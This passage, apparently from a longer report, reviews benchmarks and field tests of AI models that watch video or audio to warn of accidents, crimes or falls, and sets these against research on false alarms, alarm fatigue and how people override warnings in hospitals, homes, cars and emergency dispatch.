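The developers of these 13 models have since released newer ones. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (Cui, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in autumn 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on tasks that included warning of collisions in dashcam footage and crimes in surveillance video. A correct warning at the target moment earned full marks. The score fell by about 5% for each second the warning was early or late, and repeating a warning reduced it further.

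GPT-5.6 Luna had the best overall result, scoring 75 out of 100 on accidents and 62 on crimes when early warnings could earn credit, and 56 and 54 when they couldn't. These scores are far above 20%, but this test is easier because the models knew in advance what kind of event to watch for, and a warning ten seconds off could still keep 61% of its marks. A model that never spoke scored zero on accidents, which suggests that the accident set has no safe clips, where silence would be correct.

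General-purpose models tended to talk too much and repeat themselves. Models trained to speak up unprompted often said too little. Of these, MMDuet2 responded to none of the accidents in time, and JoyAI-VL-Interaction missed 79%. Cui and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too many examples of silence.

They then trained their own small model, partly on 600 examples of accident warnings. Its accident score rose from 42 to 88 when early warnings counted, but only from 31 to 33 when they didn't. Almost all of the gain therefore came from warning earlier, as more sensitive models also did in PaSBench-Video. Earlier warnings could help a driver, but only if the model also stays quiet on ordinary journeys. A test without such journeys cannot measure that. *Speak When You See It* recommends comparing every model with a rule that ignores the video, because such a rule sometimes scores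 surprisingly well.

An assistant in smart glasses can offer more kinds of help. *Vinci2* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces EgoServe, a benchmark built from about 128 hours of first-person video, with more than 3,000 moments at which help would be appropriate. A model has to speak at roughly the right time and offer the right kind of help, such as a safety alert, a correction or a reminder about an unfinished task. The score, F1, combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and is low if either is low.

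GPT-5-mini scored 12.5 out of 100 on safety alerts. If its sensitivity and predictive value were equal, it would miss seven of every eight dangers, and seven of every eight alerts would be false. Gong and colleagues gave the same model a memory of earlier events, which raised its score across all kinds of help from 4.7 to 8.0 but did not improve its score on safety alerts, which was 11.4. This may be because most hazards are visible at the time. GPT-5-mini is an old and small model, so its score is weak evidence about the best current systems. What counts as a hazard is also sometimes debatable. Gong and colleagues illustrate their own system with a safety alert to someone scrubbing a knife with bare hands, which many cooks would call a false alarm.

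*ProAct* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2026) separates recognising what is happening from deciding whether it calls for action. Its benchmark has 5,383 videos of 75 tasks, and annotators marked when a robot should step in during each one. The paper's own model beat strong commercial ones at this by 6.21% on an average F1 score. But the benchmark mixes crimes with cluttered desks and full rubbish bins, so a better average may not mean better detection of danger. Researchers could use the benchmark's human ratings of each task's importance to penalise a missed crime more than a missed full bin, as the threshold calculation requires.

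### Ordinary activity and refusals

An assistant also has to leave people alone when they are reading or chatting. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench*, tested this on five services that can watch, listen and speak in real time. They designed the benchmark for robots in shops, restaurants and reception areas. It includes 100 AI-generated scenes with a danger, such as a child climbing a shelf while a caregiver looks away, and 50 of ordinary activity. Nobody in the scenes asked for help, so the services had to decide whether to speak.

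| Service | Spoke when there was danger | Spoke during ordinary activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Realtime | 49% | 66% |
| Qwen Omni | 31% | 50% |
| Doubao | 24% | 22% |
| MOSS | 20% | 42% |
| Gemini Live | 17% | 24% |

Four of the five services spoke more often when nothing was wrong than in dangerous scenes. The errors included remarks other than warnings, such as a greeting to someone reading a book. Even so, a household could not have treated speech from the assistant as a sign of danger. When the services spoke in dangerous scenes, their responses averaged between 1.4 and 1.9 points out of 3.

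Feng and colleagues also tried asking each service, after the scene had ended, whether it should step in. The services then nearly always answered, but their average scores were only 0.2 to 1.6 out of 3 on dangerous scenes, compared with 2.2 to 2.7 on ordinary ones. A tendency to answer "no" regardless of the scene would produce the same pattern. If that is the reason, prompting a model more often would not make it much better at finding danger.

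The services handled refusals better. In 50 further scenes, a person turns down an offer of help and the robot should withdraw. A brief acknowledgement was an acceptable answer, and when the services spoke, they averaged between 2.5 and 2.7 points out of 3. However, leaving a visitor alone who doesn't want directions is much easier than deciding whether to believe an injured person who says "I'm fine".

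### Different answers about the same danger

A model can also recognise a danger once and miss it the next time. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) introduced PaSBench, a predecessor of PaSBench-Video with 416 risky situations in still images or written logs, in *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models*. They ran each model 16 times on every situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best, identified the danger in 71% of its answers about images and 64% of those about text. But it identified the danger all 16 times in only 55% of the image situations and 45% of the text ones.

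If every answer had an independent 71% chance of being right, the model would have got all 16 attempts right in only about 0.4% of situations. It must therefore recognise some dangers almost every time and others only occasionally. Most models identified many more dangers at least once in 16 attempts than they did on average, so they often had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it. Every situation contained a danger, so Yuan and colleagues could not measure false alarms, and a model that warned about everything might have done well.

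Asking a model more than once could catch some of these misses. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) sent 1,001 short laboratory clips to Gemini 3.8 Flash twice, with its randomness setting at zero. The model still changed its answer on 41 clips, almost all of which showed staged falls. Counting a fall if either answer reported one caused no false alarms in 499 harmless clips, but it raised sensitivity only modestly, from 67% to 72%, at twice the cost.

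### A fall detector in an occupied bedroom

Junca and Junca, who work for Senecta, a company developing the system, also tested the model in a home. They recorded one occupied bedroom for eight days with a microphone and a thermal camera, which shows body heat but not faces. A simple program selected short clips by looking for sudden sounds and movement, and Gemini judged whether each clip showed a fall.

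In 76 hours of ordinary life, Gemini reviewed 395 clips and raised no false alarms. But it recognised only four of the nine staged falls that the camera could see, and none of the 15 that ended out of view. The main cause of these misses was one sentence in its instructions saying that a person going out of view is not a fall. In one case, Gemini described someone losing their balance and dropping behind furniture, then concluded that this did not qualify as a fall under its guidelines.

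Without that sentence, Gemini detected all nine visible falls and 13 of the 15 hidden ones, but it also reported a fall both times someone lay down on the floor on purpose. A sentence in the instructions can therefore change a detector's behavior as much as a numerical threshold can. Choosing the right wording is harder than choosing a threshold, because nobody can calculate the wording from how much harm each kind of error does.

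Finding no false alarms in 76 hours is limited evidence, because it is statistically compatible with up to 1.2 a day, or more than 400 a year. A warm body was in view in only 10% of the frames, so the model had few chances to make a mistake. For the more sensitive instructions, the researchers checked only 73 of the ordinary clips, or about 14 hours, which is compatible with about six false alarms a day. In the earlier worked example, sending help without asking first was justified only if there were fewer than four false alarms a year. To show with the same confidence that a detector meets that standard, its developers would need about 11 months of recording without a false alarm.

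Laboratory results can be even more misleading. Junca and Junca built two conventional detectors from laboratory recordings. In the laboratory, they caught 94% and 100% of the staged falls, with false alarms on about 1% of harmless clips. In the bedroom, they raised about 24 and 14 false alarms a day.

Newer models did not do better either. With identical instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 86% of the falls in one set of laboratory clips, Gemini 3.7 Flash caught 80% and Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 69%. The out-of-view sentence doesn't explain the whole difference, because even without it, version 3.7 did better than 3.8. A company would need to retest fall detection each time it updates the model behind its assistant.

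Gemini also did not report a fall in any of the 22 clips that began with the person already on the floor, because its instructions asked only about someone collapsing. If the first program missed the moment of the fall, the person could lie there unnoticed. A detector that looks for people lying down would avoid this problem, but it would also react to naps. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for older adults that starts a 60-second safety check if someone is lying down or has their eyes closed. Its designers expect dozing in a chair or lying on a sofa to trigger the check. A sleeper who didn't hear the robot's question would then trigger an emergency response, but they have not yet measured how often this would happen.

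### What sound adds

Sound helps most when the camera cannot see what happened. With an earlier set of instructions, Gemini reported ten of the 15 hidden falls in the bedroom with sound and five without it. For falls in full view, sound helped with one set of instructions and slightly hurt with the other. Sound also made harmless events look worse. Under the earlier instructions, Gemini mistook both deliberate lie-downs for falls with sound and neither without it.

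A microphone alone would produce many more false alarms. Junca and Junca cite an older acoustic fall detector that raised 32 an hour. Its designers reduced this to five an hour, which is still 120 a day, by estimating how high above the floor each sound came from. A general-purpose model might do better because it can also use speech, such as someone saying "I can't get up".

An assistant would first have to hear the words correctly. Feng and colleagues tested the five live services on recordings of two people talking in an echoing room, most with other voices nearby. The services made transcription errors equivalent to 54% to 82% of the characters spoken, and attributed speech to the right person 69% to 81% of the time. Removing background noise reduced the transcription errors of three services but made all five slightly worse at telling who was speaking. An assistant that mixes up the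 speakers could easily mistake the victim for the attacker. The recordings were difficult, as a quarrel heard over a television would be.

### Delay and cost

PaSBench-Video let the models take as long as they needed to answer, but in a real home the danger would continue in the meantime. The fastest model, GPT-5.4 mini, took a median of 3.5 seconds per answer in May 2026, longer than the median gap of 3 seconds between the first sign of danger and the accident. Two small, self-hosted Qwen models took over 100 seconds.

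Monitoring one camera continuously, with one call every three seconds, would have cost more than $2,000 a day with the leading commercial models and up to $12,000 with Claude Opus 4.7. Cheaper open models would have cost $49 to $109 a day but were far too slow. The test made calls ten times as often, and monitoring at that rate would have cost about ten times as much.

A small screening program removes most of this cost. In the bedroom, it sent Gemini about ten clips an hour at a little under one cent each, or roughly $2 a day. But Junca and Junca note that a slow, quiet collapse in a busy room would not trigger their program.

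Their system was still slow. Half the reviews of bedroom clips took more than 21 seconds, and one in ten took more than 74. For part of the study, Gemini took minutes to answer or did not answer at all. Such delays may be acceptable after a fall, but not when someone is choking. The live services that Feng and colleagues tested were much faster, typically starting to speak one to four seconds after a request. An assistant needs that speed to prevent accidents, but those services mostly stayed silent when they saw danger.

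## What repeated false alarms do to people's responses

An assistant that announces a fall helps only once someone responds. People who have heard many alarms that needed no response may react slowly to the next one or ignore it, a problem called *alarm fatigue*. Researchers have studied it most closely in intensive care, where monitors sound alarms all day and staff can check afterwards what was wrong with the patient.

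In 2010, the press reported a death at an American hospital. A monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### Alarms in intensive care

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) cites that case as one of the reasons for its study, which recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced about 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed.

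Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms against the stored heart tracings, blood pressure and medical records, and found that 88.8% were false. Ordinary movement caused some of the false alarms. For example, brushing teeth can produce a tracing that looks like a deadly rhythm.

The 88.8% false-alarm rate is based on only about 3% of the audible alarms, and one patient with a weak heart signal produced 45% of the alarms judged. But that patient alone can't explain the high rate, because even if all of those alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

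Other alarms were correct but useless. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, but nobody raised the monitor's upper limit from 130. The resulting alarms, together with repeated alerts about an irregular rhythm the staff already knew about, averaged 211 an hour for six days.

### Why published figures run from 15% to over 99%

A *non-actionable* alarm needs no response, even if the monitor measured correctly. Some studies count only technical errors as false alarms, while others also count all non-actionable alarms, so their figures for the same ward can differ widely.

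Drew and colleagues judged 87% of the 3,861 San Francisco alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal heart rhythm, to be false. Of the 502 true alarms, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Without that patient's 334 alarms, about 99.7% of the total were non-actionable by that standard.

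But a hospital could not safely silence that 99.7% by making the monitor wait 30 seconds before sounding, because the wait would also delay the alarms for the 12 long episodes. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. The researchers call a 30-second delay too extreme and suggest ten seconds, which would have removed 85% of those 168 true alarms.

Reviews often mix counts of false alarms with counts of non-actionable alarms, which need no clinical intervention. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which 15.3% of alarms were false and 70.8% valid, then cites a range of 85% to 99% for non-actionable alarms. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (Sowan, Staggers and colleagues, 2021) gives 86% to 99.5% as the share of "false" alarms,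 which probably includes many that were only non-actionable.

An older count of 2,176 alarms in a children's unit separates the categories better. Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (2020), in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, report that 68% were false, 26% came from staff handling the patient, and only 5% led to a change in treatment. The false-alarm share is therefore either 68% or about 94%, depending on whether alarms caused by staff handling count as false.

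Duration is a cruder measure of needless alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. Many of these were probably needless, but a brief drop in oxygen can still be real.

An evaluation of a home assistant needs to count both its correct detections and the interruptions that people found unnecessary. If the assistant correctly detects that someone has slipped, and they get up laughing, its developers may count the alert as correct even though the family will probably remember it as one more interruption.

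### How long nurses take to respond

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. About 87% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward were non-actionable. Nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours.

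This looks like alarm fatigue, but a nurse whose patients set off many alarms may also be busy. The analysis allowed for differences between nurses, but the same nurse could still have been busier at some times than at others.

A larger study by the same group, filmed in 2014 and 2015, took more of these factors into account. It covered 100 children, 38 nurses and 551 hours. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, or about 0.4%, close to the share of real alerts in the earlier example of a home that gets one false alarm a week. This time, exposure to non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time, as Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports. Other things did:

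| Circumstance | Response time | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes with more than two |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes with more |
| Child on the complex care service | 5.3 minutes | 11.1 minutes if not |
| Child's earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes if not |
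| No family in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes with family present |

These are associations, and several have more than one explanation. Nurses may respond more slowly to a child's alarm when the mother is in the room because she would call out if something were wrong. New nurses may respond faster because they haven't yet grown tired of alarms, or because they can't yet tell which ones matter.

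The nurses responded to actionable alarms in under one minute on average, compared with seven minutes across all alarms, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*. The average for actionable alarms is a rough estimate because there were only 50 of them, and it could hide a disastrous delay. Still, it suggests that the nurses had not stopped noticing alarms altogether.

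### Desensitisation, discounting and workload

Slow responses have at least three possible explanations. People may become desensitised, so the sound no longer catches their attention. They may notice the alarm but discount it because it is usually wrong. Or they may believe it but be too busy to respond.

The 2017 results fit discounting best. Nurses responded fastest when the type of alarm or the child's history made real danger more likely. But desensitisation could build up over years, and a two-hour window would not detect that. Livernois, in *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, quotes the researchers as suggesting that long-term exposure may matter more than short-term exposure. The faster responses of new nurses are consistent with this. Livernois also reports that response times grew by 15% with every hour of a shift. At that rate, a nurse would take about three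 times as long to respond after eight hours, which seems more likely to reflect tiredness or workload than a judgement about the alarms.

Laboratory experiments give clearer evidence of discounting. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when 25% of the alarms were real, they answered roughly 25%. The other 10% of students tended to answer either all the alarms or none. Fernandes and colleagues cite a similar finding that nurses respond to about 10% of alarms if they believe that 10% are real.

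Matching is reasonable only if people can tell the alarms apart. If ten alarms sound identical and one is real, someone who answers one at random has a 10% chance of choosing the right one. They should answer all ten if missing the real one would be worse than checking them all, and none if it wouldn't. But if the alarms differ and the person answers the most worrying one, they may catch nearly every emergency while ignoring 90% of the alarms. The nurses in Philadelphia seem to have done something like this.

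Workload also matters, although it is hard to separate from reliability. Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, had 30 nurses and nursing assistants look after three mannequins in a simulator. Half used a monitor's default settings, which produced 18 alarms. For the other half, the researchers adjusted the settings to the patient and removed seven alarms that needed no action. This second group dealt with 86.7% of its alarms, compared with 68.9% in the first group, and rated its workload lower.

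That result is weaker than it looks because the adjusted monitor gave fewer alarms and a larger share of them were actionable, eight of 11 compared with eight of 18 by default. Participants also dealt with fewer alarms in total, about 9.5 on average instead of 12.4. The study counted ignoring a useless status message against them, although ignoring it may have been sensible.

The three explanations call for different remedies in a home. If people discount alerts, the assistant should include a reason to believe each one, such as "I heard a crash, and nobody has moved for two minutes." If people are desensitised, the assistant has to interrupt less often for a long time. Workload is probably the smallest problem at one alert a week, though an alert can still come while someone is busy bathing a baby.

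### Acting on an alarm and relaxing without one

A daughter can trust an assistant in her father's flat in two ways. She can drive over when it sends her an alert, which psychologists call *compliance*, and she can skip phoning him because it hasn't sent one, which they call *reliance*. In the simplest account, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. After driving over for six false alarms, she may ignore the seventh alert. If the assistant fails to detect her father lying on the floor, she will start phoning him again.

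False alarms may do more damage than this account implies. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had students do a tracking task while an imperfect automated aid watched for faults in a simulated system. Missed faults seemed to reduce only reliance, while false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more. One possible reason is that a false alarm is conspicuous and makes the whole system look incompetent.

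In that experiment, people could find out when the aid had missed something. In a home, people often don't learn of a near miss. A father who falls, lies on the floor for an hour and gets up may tell nobody, so his daughter keeps assuming that no alert means he is safe. False alarms can therefore make her respond too little to alerts, while unnoticed misses let her rely too much on the absence of one.

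### Tornado warnings and the "cry wolf" effect

Weather warnings resemble a home assistant's warnings more closely than hospital alarms do, because they reach untrained people who have other things to do and rarely face the danger. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm histories. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that a similar tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. They did not observe how people responded to warnings, so their results can't establish that disbelief caused the extra casualties.

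Surveys have found less cause for concern. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. People's beliefs about the share of false alarms were unrelated to the actual share in their county, and the actual share did not predict whether they said they took shelter. Those who thought false alarms were more common were somewhat more likely to report taking shelter. People may act differently during an alarm than they report in a survey, but these results are still evidence against a simple rule that every false alarm lowers the response to the next.

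LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, ran a laboratory test of how false alarms affect decisions. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Both very high and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, and lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved both compliance with the advice and the quality of decisions.

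The cry-wolf effect is probably real but varies a lot with the setting. A tornado warning comes from a public authority, and people can check it by looking at the sky or turning on the television. An assistant that says "someone may have fallen" lacks that authority, and checking means getting out of bed. A household would also know at once that most of the assistant's alerts were false, whereas the people in the survey had little idea how many tornado warnings were.

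### Software that listens to emergency calls

The best test of whether better detection leads to better responses comes from Copenhagen, where software from the Danish company Corti listened to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Early on, the World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* reported that the software could spot 95% of arrests, compared with 73% for the city's dispatchers.

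Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021). Whenever the software flagged a suspected cardiac arrest, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an on-screen alert or suppressed it. After excluding false alerts and other ineligible calls, the researchers compared the two groups using the remaining 654 confirmed arrests.

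Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, and recognition took 1.7 minutes either way. They gave instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with alerts and 61.9% of calls without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Yet across all 169,049 calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. Part of the reason the alerts showed no clear benefit in the trial is that it compared only arrests the software had flagged. Dispatchers recognised nine in ten of those unaided, so alerts could raise recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, and its result is compatible with a benefit of up to about 7.

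The dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts. Only 17.8% of the software's alerts were for real cardiac arrests, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. In the group that saw alerts, dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests that the software had flagged correctly. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, but the trial can't show whether they distrusted the software, were absorbed in the call or had heard something that suggested there was no arrest.

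If dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. Many people would accept 28 extra ambulances to save a life, but recognising an arrest doesn't guarantee survival, because someone still has to start compressions and an ambulance still has to arrive in time.

Seattle now uses Corti's software for a different purpose. Since December 2023, the software has listened to all of the fire department's 911 medical calls and prompted dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance at once, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026). The department says transfers rose by 32% and that it doesn't penalise dispatchers who ignore a prompt, but it has no figures on whether callers are better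 off. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Danish trial, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, but they did not.

Obeying a mistaken alert in Copenhagen sends an ambulance to someone who doesn't need one, while in Seattle it can leave someone who needs an ambulance waiting for hours. A designer who wants people to heed more alerts should therefore first work out what happens when an alert is wrong.

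### When people ignore half of the alerts

When an alert depends on a person's response, the chance of help in an emergency is the share of emergencies the assistant detects (its sensitivity) multiplied by the share of real alerts that people heed. Suppose one assistant detects 95% of emergencies but raises so many false alarms that its household heeds only half of its real alerts. The household then responds to 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%, of emergencies. If a less sensitive assistant detects 80% of emergencies and its household heeds 90% of its real alerts, the household responds to 72%. The first household would need to heed about 76% of real alerts to match that rate.

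These numbers are invented, and the comparison should rest on the share of *real* alerts that people answer. The Philadelphia nurses responded slowly to most alarms but quickly to the actionable ones. If a family can recognise the alerts that matter as well as the nurses did, the sensitive assistant may still be the better choice.

The threshold for asking should also account for people becoming less responsive after false alarms. In the earlier illustrative figures, a needless question does 0.1 units of harm and a timely one averts 90. Suppose each needless question also makes the household one percentage point less likely to respond in an emergency during the next year. With one emergency every five years and 95% sensitivity, that adds 0.17 units of harm, more than the interruption itself, and raises the threshold from 0.11% to about 0.30%. Nobody has measured the real effect of one extra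 question, and judging by the tornado surveys, it could be close to zero.

### Why a household is not a ward

An assistant that raises 53 false alarms a year, as in the earlier example, produces about as many alarms in a year as one San Francisco hospital bed produced in seven hours. People may recover their attention between alerts a week apart, so the desensitisation seen in hospitals might hardly occur. But with one emergency every five years, the household would hear about 265 false alarms between real emergencies, so it would have almost no experience of the assistant being right.

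Nurses get that experience constantly, and they also have training and colleagues. In interviews with Lu and colleagues, nurses in Taiwan described widening the alarm limits for stable patients, rushing together to red alarms and teaching juniors which sounds matter. An exhausted nurse hands over to someone fresh at the end of a shift, but a woman caring for her husband at home may be the only person who hears the alert, at any hour and for years. If she falls, there may be nobody else to hear it.

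Untrained relatives can still respond well. In *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi*, a caregiver describes hearing an alarm, seeing that a child's oxygen had dropped to 89 and calling a nurse, who increased the supply. But that caregiver had a nurse nearby to judge the alarm and act on it. About half of the caregivers surveyed also said they never heard an alarm during their child's stay.

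False alarms can also make an unanswered question weaker evidence of danger. Suppose people who are fine answer 95% of the assistant's questions and someone who is unconscious answers none. An unanswered question is then 20 times as likely in an emergency, which raises a 0.4% chance of danger to about 7%, enough to justify sending help given the illustrative costs. If people who are fine grow so tired of being asked that they answer only half the time, an unanswered question is only twice as likely in an emergency. It then raises the chance of danger to only 0.8%, and the assistant can no longer reliably tell whether someone is unconscious or ignoring it.

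## How people override warnings, and what an override means

An *override* is a deliberate dismissal, cancellation or disabling of the assistant, such as saying "I'm fine", pressing cancel or pulling out the plug. It is clearer than silence because it shows that the person noticed the assistant and refused it, but it doesn't show that they are safe. They may only have dropped a pan, or they may have a head injury they don't realise is serious, or an attacker standing over them. The largest records of overrides come from hospitals, where software warns doctors about the drugs they prescribe and logs whether they go ahead anyway.

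### Prescribing alerts

Doctors override most of the warnings they get when ordering drugs by computer. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Pharmacists and physicians who checked the records judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. At least 63% of overrides of allergy warnings were appropriate in every study that judged them, but for drug interaction warnings the share ranged from 0% to 95%. All five studies that looked for adverse drug effects found more of them after inappropriate overrides.

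In some of these overrides, the doctor took the alert's advice but kept the drug. Common reasons included "will monitor" and "will adjust the dose as recommended". So a high override rate doesn't prove that alerts are useless. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing with alerts.

Still, many alerts deserve to be dismissed. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), three clinicians reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul and judged only 28 (7.3%) relevant to the patient. The sample came from 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts was probably higher overall. The reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant.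 Doctors overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, so they didn't reliably pick out the ones that mattered.

### Smoke alarms without batteries

A doctor who dismisses an alert will still see the next one, but people at home often silence a device permanently. Ionisation smoke alarms react to cooking as well as to tiny particles from flames. Photoelectric alarms, which use light, respond faster to smouldering fires and raise fewer nuisance alarms.

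*Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality* (Mueller, Sidman and colleagues, 2008) compared the two types of alarm in 761 households in Washington State. *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?* (Yang, Jones and colleagues) describes a longer randomised trial in rural Iowa. *Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes* (Fazzini, Perkins and Grossman, 2000) describes an earlier comparison that was not randomised and covered only four villages, two with each type.

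| Study | Outcome | Ionisation | Photoelectric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alaska | Disconnected after 6 months | 19% | 4% |
| Washington | Not working after 9 months | 20% | 5% |
| Iowa, nearest the kitchen | Not working after 42 months | 20% | 14% |

*Not all smoke alarms created equal* (Tormey, 2008) reports that when smoke alarms in Washington didn't work, the most common cause was a disconnected or missing battery, which residents most often blamed on nuisance alarms. Only 80% of ionisation alarms still worked, compared with 95% of photoelectric ones, so a working ionisation alarm would have had to detect about 19% more fires than a working photoelectric alarm to make up the difference.

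The link is weaker in Iowa, where missing batteries explained only 40 of the 105 failures. Alarms whose owners reported a nuisance alarm in the past year had about half the odds of still working. That probably understates the effect, because an alarm that someone disconnected two years earlier could not have gone off in the past year.

People remove these batteries even though working alarms cut the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%, according to Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024). One reason may be that they almost never hear an alarm go off for a real fire. Pharoah, Zweig and colleagues (2022), in *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements*, followed 1,200 devices in Cape Town for a year. Eleven sounded for a real fire, which probably saved lives. At that rate, a single device would do so about once in 109 years. Dust,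 insects and household smoke, however, caused so many false alarms that some residents took their devices down.

In *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* (Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues, 2015), 38 of 39 intensive-care nurses surveyed agreed that nuisance alarms lead staff to turn alarms off when they shouldn't.

### Drivers who switch warnings off

How long drivers keep a warning off depends heavily on its form. Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert And Lane Departure Warning Systems*, collected data from 1,958 General Motors cars for about a year. Chevrolet drivers, whose cars could only beep, kept the lane warning off for 71% of their driving time. Cadillac drivers who chose a vibrating seat kept it off for 38%. Both groups kept the collision warning off for much less time, 17% with beeps and 6% with vibration.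 Collision warnings were also much rarer. Warnings of an imminent collision typically came about once per 100 miles, compared with 37 times for lane warnings.

Drivers were not randomly assigned to beeps or vibration, and Cadillac owners may differ from Chevrolet owners in other ways. But the gap is large, and IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, found a smaller one in the same direction. Its *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports that lane-warning systems were on in 54% of cars that used vibration and 46% of those that used sound.

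The General Motors study also found that drivers switched lane warnings off more and more until about 10,000 miles, or roughly a year of driving, after which their behavior settled. A company that tests a home assistant for a month could therefore miss most of the people who will eventually unplug it.

By 2023, drivers had become more tolerant of lane departure systems. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) found the systems switched on in 87% of 2,384 cars, up from 51% seven years earlier. About two-thirds of the newer sample were Mazdas and Volvos, whose drivers mostly leave these systems on, but rates also rose within other brands. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) attributes the increase to vibrating warnings and designs that make the systems slightly harder to turn off.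 Systems that drivers had to disable through a menu were 15% more likely to be on than those they could turn off with a button.

Audible speed warnings were on in only 14% of the cars that had them, while 70% of cars with speed warnings had at least the visual one on. Drivers had not switched off all the others themselves, because at least one Mazda model left the factory with the warning off. A home assistant could likewise annoy people less by flashing a light or vibrating a watch. But as Cox and colleagues note, drivers easily miss a purely visual warning, and someone asleep in the next room would miss a light in the kitchen.

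### An alert that was almost impossible to dismiss

Designers could also respond to overrides by making them difficult. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial of 1,981 clinicians, published in 2010. Their alert appeared when a clinician ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin. Penn Medicine calls it a "nearly hard stop" because it blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The clinician had to phone the pharmacy, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*.

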